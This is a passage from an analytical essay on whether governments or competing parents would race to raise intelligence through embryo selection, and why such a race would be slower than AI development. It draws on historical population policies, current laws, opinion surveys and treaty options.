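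Iterated selection makes the idea more plausible, because it might double the pool of exceptional people within nine years after the first cohort starts work. Suppose the leader is ten years ahead of its rival in raising a cohort, and each country's research doubles in speed when its cohort starts work. In those ten years, the leader makes 20 years' worth of progress and the rival makes ten. Once the rival's own cohort is at work, it can make the missing ten years' worth of progress in five years. If it could also read everything the leader had discovered up to two years before, it would be only four years' worth of progress behind, which it could cover in two years.

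Each further round of enhancement would take decades. The first enhanced researchers might invent a better method at 30, but the children who benefited from it would need another 20 to 25 years to begin work. Only about four such generations would fit in a century, while AI companies can use a new model to help build the next one within months.

More intelligent researchers could not gather some of the evidence any faster, either. Sparrow points out that it takes a long time to learn whether a genetic change has had the intended effect. With untested combinations of genes, it would be reckless to begin the next round before the children born in the last one had grown up.

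AI could shorten this delay by making better predictions from existing data. An enhancement lead would then depend partly on a lead in AI, and a rival that obtained the AI could use it to improve its own scores.

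## Whether governments would race for a reward a generation away

An enhancement race needs governments that will pay now for results their successors will enjoy. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a benefit of 100 that arrives in 25 years is worth

100/1.05²⁵ ≈ 30

today. This alone would not rule out a programme, which would still be worthwhile if the eventual benefit were more than about 3.4 times the cost.

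Politicians also have reason to hold back because they will probably have left office before the benefits arrive. If a party has a 60% chance of winning each election and elections come every four years, its chance of winning all six in the next 25 years is about 5%. A leader who cared only about benefits that arrived during an unbroken run in power would therefore give a benefit 25 years away about a twentieth of the weight they otherwise would. This is an extreme case, since most leaders also care about their country's future and their own reputation, but money for embryo selection still has to come from something voters would notice sooner.

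AI pays off much faster, and private investors cover much of the cost. A company can sell access to a model within months of training it, and an army can try the same model on its own work that year. At a 5% discount rate, a benefit of 100 a year from now is worth about 95 today. Investors can't profit from enhanced adults in the same way, because a company that tests embryos is paid by the parents and has no claim on what the children later invent.

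Governments do pay for some benefits that take years to arrive. They fund primary schools more than a decade before the pupils start paying taxes, but the pupils' parents are voters who value a good school right away.

### Four attempts to improve a population

No government has run a race like this one, but several have tried to make their people healthier, more numerous or more capable because they feared falling behind.

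Britain acted to improve children's health after the Boer War of 1899–1902, though the full benefit would take a generation to arrive. The army had turned away roughly two thirds of the men who volunteered in Manchester, and politicians of all parties began to demand "national efficiency", often with Germany as their model. Some eugenicists said the British were degenerating and wanted the poor to have fewer children. In 1904 a government committee reported no good evidence of such a decline and recommended better food and medical care for children. Parliament allowed local councils to provide school meals in 1906 and required medical inspections in schools from 1907.

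The results of the reforms are hard to measure. Doctors who examined about 2.4 million men for the army in 1917–18 put only 36% in the top grade, but most of those men had left school before the reforms. Germany does not seem to have treated British school meals as a threat. Parliament passed a law in 1913 to confine people it called mentally defective, but it rejected a bill for voluntary sterilisation in 1931.

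Between the world wars, several European governments tried to raise their birth rates, partly to have more soldiers. France, which had about 40 million people in 1914 compared with Germany's roughly 67 million, restricted contraception in 1920 and later expanded payments to families. In 1927 Mussolini set Italy a target of 60 million people by mid-century, up from about 40 million, and taxed bachelors. From 1933 Nazi Germany lent money to newly married couples and cancelled a quarter of the loan for each child, but refused the loans to Jews and to people it judged hereditarily unfit.

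Italy's birth rate fell anyway, from about 27 per thousand people in 1927 to about 23 a decade later, and the country had only about 47 million people in 1950. Germany's birth rate rose from 14.7 per thousand in 1933 to about 20 in 1939, though the recovery from the Depression explains much of the increase. France did respond to its rivals. French campaigners cited German and Italian births in arguing for more support, and the country adopted a generous Family Code in July 1939.

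The closest precedent for a slow race over population is not reassuring. Germany went to war in September 1939, when the first children born under its loan scheme were about five years old. A government that invests in the next generation may still start a war long before that generation can fight.

The United States acted much faster after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Eleven months later, President Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about $1 billion over four years for student loans, graduate fellowships, laboratory equipment and tests to identify able pupils. American universities awarded about three times as many doctorates in 1970 as in 1958. The Act was only one cause, since the student population was growing and other agencies were also spending heavily on science.

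The Soviet Union did not try to match the Act. Its school reform of December 1958, made for domestic reasons, sent older pupils to work part-time in factories and on farms.

Singapore's Graduate Mothers' Scheme came closest to the aim of an enhancement race. In 1983 the prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, warned that educated women were having too few children. He believed intelligence was about 80% inherited, so he expected the country's talent pool to shrink. The next year, the government offered graduate mothers who had a third child priority in choosing schools. It also offered S$10,000 to poor, less educated women under 30 who agreed to sterilisation after one or two children.

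Many people found the scheme insulting, including some of the graduates it was meant to help. Partly because of this, the governing party's share of the vote fell by about 13 percentage points in the December 1984 election. The government dropped the school priority in 1985, and no neighbouring country copied the scheme. The party had lost votes within a year, while any effect on the workforce would have come after 2000.

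### What made these governments act

The British and American reforms each followed a visible shock. In Britain, recruiting officers had rejected thousands of men, and before the American reforms, anyone with a suitable radio could hear Sputnik's signal. Lee had only census figures and a theory of inheritance, and he failed to convince the public.

A shock led to action only when people already wanted a policy. Officials in Washington had been working on federal aid for students before Sputnik, and British reformers had campaigned for school meals before the Boer War. Fear of a rival then let both groups win the argument. In the interwar cases, the shock was the losses of the First World War, and the demand for a policy came from nationalist ideology.

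The policies that lasted also gave people something quickly. British children got a meal the same day, and American students got a loan the same year. Embryo selection for intelligence offers no such quick benefit. If a rival announced an enhancement programme, a frightened government would probably find it easier to spend money on universities, immigration or AI.

The birth of the first gene-edited babies in 2018 was the kind of event that might start a race, but no government is known to have responded by starting its own programme. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. This is only weak evidence about a race to enhance intelligence, because He Jiankui, the scientist who edited the embryos, was not trying to raise intelligence. Governments might react very differently to news that another country's children born from selected embryos were doing unusually well at school.

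### States that might look further ahead

The bioethicist G. Owen Schaefer argued in The Conversation in 2016 that genetic enhancement was more likely to emerge in China than in the West. Surveys had found more support for it in China and India, which also had looser rules. Chinese leaders also depend less on public opinion and can do more to shape it. He thought that if China went ahead, opponents elsewhere would have to choose between falling behind and adopting a practice they considered wrong.

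In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom named China and Singapore as countries that might promote selection, because both have long-term population policies.

Singapore's experience in 1984 counts against both arguments. Lee had been prime minister for 25 years, faced almost no opposition in parliament, and believed in the policy, yet voters made his government retreat. China's record is more favourable to the arguments, since it enforced its one-child policy for about 35 years despite great resentment. But that policy lowered births almost at once, so officials could report success every year, which they could not do with a programme to raise intelligence.

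Governments could also have tried something similar already. Suppose a state recruited sperm donors whose IQs averaged 30 points above the mean, and half of the variation in IQ came from genes whose effects add up. A child inherits half of the donor's genes, so the expected gain would be

30 × ½ × ½ = 7.5 points

That is about three times the 2.4 points from choosing the best of ten embryos. The technology is decades old and cheap, but no government has built a national programme on it. Most couples want a child of their own, which explains much of this, but governments have not tried it even with the many people who use donors anyway.

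Claims of a secret advantage can still create pressure to race. In *Chinese Eugenics*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2013) wrote that China had been running "the world's largest and most successful eugenics program" for over thirty years, and feared that the West would decline as a result. China's population policies had included eugenic aims, but the country had no known programme to select embryos for intelligence. A politician who believed such a claim might demand an American programme in response, as politicians in the 1950s demanded more missiles.

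Falling birth rates may be a stronger motive than any of these. Willy and Faria argue in *Techno-natalism* (2025) that countries that use reproductive technology well could gain an advantage over those that don't. At 2023 birth rates, the average woman would have about 1.0 children in China and 0.7 in South Korea, below the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population stable. France's President Macron has called for "demographic rearmament", including better access to fertility treatment, and in 2024 China's government called for more insurance cover for it.

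This motive largely avoids the problem of delay. A couple who get government-funded IVF have a baby within a year or two and may be grateful to the government. Willy and Faria cite an estimate that demand for IVF is about 3,000 treatment cycles a year per million people. In 2018 the United States provided 922 cycles per million people and China 759, so meeting demand would take three or four times as many. The clinics needed for a national enhancement programme could therefore exist before any government decided to have one, and ranking the embryos would cost little extra.

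However, ranking embryos does not produce more babies, and public support for IVF could fall if people came to associate it with eugenics. In Israel, the share of children born through subsidised IVF rose from 1.7% in 1995 to 5.8% in 2021, but the programme's aims are still more births and fewer inherited diseases. This suggests that a country can have a large natalist programme without going on to select for intelligence.

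### Law and public opinion in late 2026

Schaefer's account of the law is now out of date, because China and India have tightened their rules. Neither currently allows the practice he expected to emerge there:

| Country | Selecting embryos for intelligence | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Legal, and companies sell it | Blocked, because the drug regulator may not consider applications |
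| China | Rules confine embryo testing to medical purposes | A crime since 2021 |
| India | A 2021 law confines embryo testing to genetic disease | Contrary to national guidelines |
| United Kingdom | Clinics may select only against serious inherited illness | Illegal |
| Germany | Clinics may test only for severe disease or a high risk of losing the pregnancy | Illegal |
| France | Clinics may select only against serious disease | Illegal |

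*Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* (Munday and Savulescu, 2021) reports that Australia, Italy and Switzerland also limit selection to avoiding disease. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits eugenic practices "aiming at the selection of persons", though Willy and Faria note that it is unclear whether an embryo counts as a person.

The United States is therefore the exception, but its government has no programme and leaves the choice to parents. Laws can change quickly, particularly in China, but a government that wanted to promote selection for intelligence would first have to reverse a position it has recently taken.

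Professional opinion is also hostile to polygenic embryo selection. In a 2021 statement, *The use of polygenic risk scores in pre-implantation genetic testing*, European geneticists called the practice premature even for disease and called for a public debate first. In *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, Ishii (2026) urges policymakers to consider a ban, with possible exceptions later for serious diseases that appear in adulthood.

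American public opinion depends heavily on how the question is asked. In a 2025 survey of 1,100 people for the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank that favours restrictions, four in five voters had at least some concerns about embryo screening (EPPC, *Embryo Genetic Screening Polling and Policies*, 2025). Most of Trump's voters would outlaw screening for predicted intelligence (The Federalist, *4 in 5 Americans Are Concerned About Silicon Valley's Unregulated Embryo Screening*, 2025).

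People answer differently when they imagine choosing for themselves. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,467 Americans chose between two embryos. They avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease, and 61% said they were willing to screen for non-medical traits. These results may overstate support for enhancement, because avoiding low intelligence is easier to defend than seeking high intelligence, although a clinic can describe the same ranking of embryos as either one.

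### Parents as the competitors

A person can want a ban for everyone and still use the technology while it is legal, because they fear that other people's children will get ahead. Enhancement could then spread through competition between families, even if no government plans it.

Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023) surveyed 6,823 Americans about this kind of competition. They asked some respondents to imagine that they were already having IVF and could select an embryo safely and for free, raising the child's chance of attending one of the country's top 100 colleges from 3% to 5%. On average, these respondents said they were 43% likely to do it. Graduates were more willing than others, at 48% against 40%. A participant in *SRG 4* noted the opposite pattern in 2004, when wealthier and better educated Americans were less keen on embryo selection than others.

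The number of college places is fixed, so families cannot all gain. If half of all families used selection and it improved their children's odds as the survey described, about 3.75% of the selected children would get a place, compared with 2.25% of the others. That gap would give the remaining parents a reason to use selection too, and once everyone did, each child's chance would return to 3%. Families would have spent a lot of money for no extra places, but the country would have a slightly more intelligent generation that its government had not paid for.

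The survey also tested whether people are more willing to use selection when others do. Those who heard that 90% of parents used it were about 5 points more willing than those who heard that 10% did. If behaviour followed these answers, each 10-point rise in use would add only about 0.6 points to willingness. An initial rise of 10 points would grow to about 10.7 in total, far from a runaway race. But nobody told the participants that their own child would lose out if others used selection, and that fear could be much stronger than the wish to conform.

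For now, IVF itself is the main limit on embryo selection, though eggs made from stem cells could change that. If 2.5% of American babies came from IVF and 43% of those parents used selection, it would affect about 1.1% of births. At 2.4 IQ points per child, the average for the whole cohort would rise by less than 0.03 points. The actual market is much smaller. According to City News Service's *Super babies?*, a full cycle of sequencing and selection costs between $50,000 and $200,000, and estimates put the number of such children worldwide in the hundreds in 2025.

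Parents' aims would also differ somewhat from a government's. In *SRG 4*, a participant pointed out that people choosing sperm donors care about height, looks and health as well as education. If parents selected equally for intelligence and three unrelated traits, they would raise intelligence half as much as if they selected for it alone. Some of the selection for other traits would be wasted, since being tall gives a child little advantage when other children are tall too.

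Governments might join in later for the sake of fairness. In 2014 Dominic Cummings, then known as an adviser to Britain's education secretary, predicted that parents would inevitably select embryos for intelligence. He worried that only the rich could afford it, so he suggested that "a national health system should fund everybody to do this", as PoliticsHome (2025) recounts. Such a policy would offer voters something within one term of office, and it could grow into a national programme even if no one in government had planned to outdo a rival.

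### Who could stop

In a race between states, a treaty would mainly have to restrain governments. If parents drove the contest, each government would also have to restrain its own citizens, including those who travelled abroad. It would have no programme it could close to end the contest, and other states might trust its promises less because they doubted it could stop its clinics even if it wanted to.

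Private tutoring is a useful comparison. South Korea's military government banned most of it in 1980, but families kept hiring tutors in secret, and the Constitutional Court struck down the ban in 2000. By 2024, about 80% of the country's schoolchildren received private lessons. China banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects in 2021, and part of the business moved underground at higher prices. Both governments took strong measures, but parents still wanted an advantage in the same examinations.

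Embryo selection should be easier to restrict than tutoring because it needs a laboratory and a doctor who could lose their licence, though the embryos can be ranked anywhere. British law restricts the country's own clinics but has little power over a company abroad. In December 2025 the Guardian reported that some British IVF patients were using data protection law to obtain their embryos' genetic data, which they sent to an American company for predictions of IQ and height. They could then ask their clinic to implant the embryo they preferred.

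The United States is best placed to slow the trade in tests for an embryo's predicted intelligence, because most of the best-known companies are based there. EPPC suggests that Congress could ban the tests or limit their sale and advertising. That would remove the main suppliers, but the scores are small files and companies could move abroad, so an international agreement would have to cover the countries that might host them. Stopping the leading AI developers would be simpler in one respect, because they are few and need enormous numbers of chips. But their governments have more reason to want them to continue.

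A contest between parents would probably be less dangerous than one between states, since the children would not be part of a military plan and most families would use methods with small effects. Iterated selection, however, would probably need government funding, and the government would have to wait a generation for the reward. A treaty that banned only state programmes of iterated selection would leave ordinary clinics alone. It would be much easier to agree on than a ban on all selection, and it would address the method most likely to alarm a rival.
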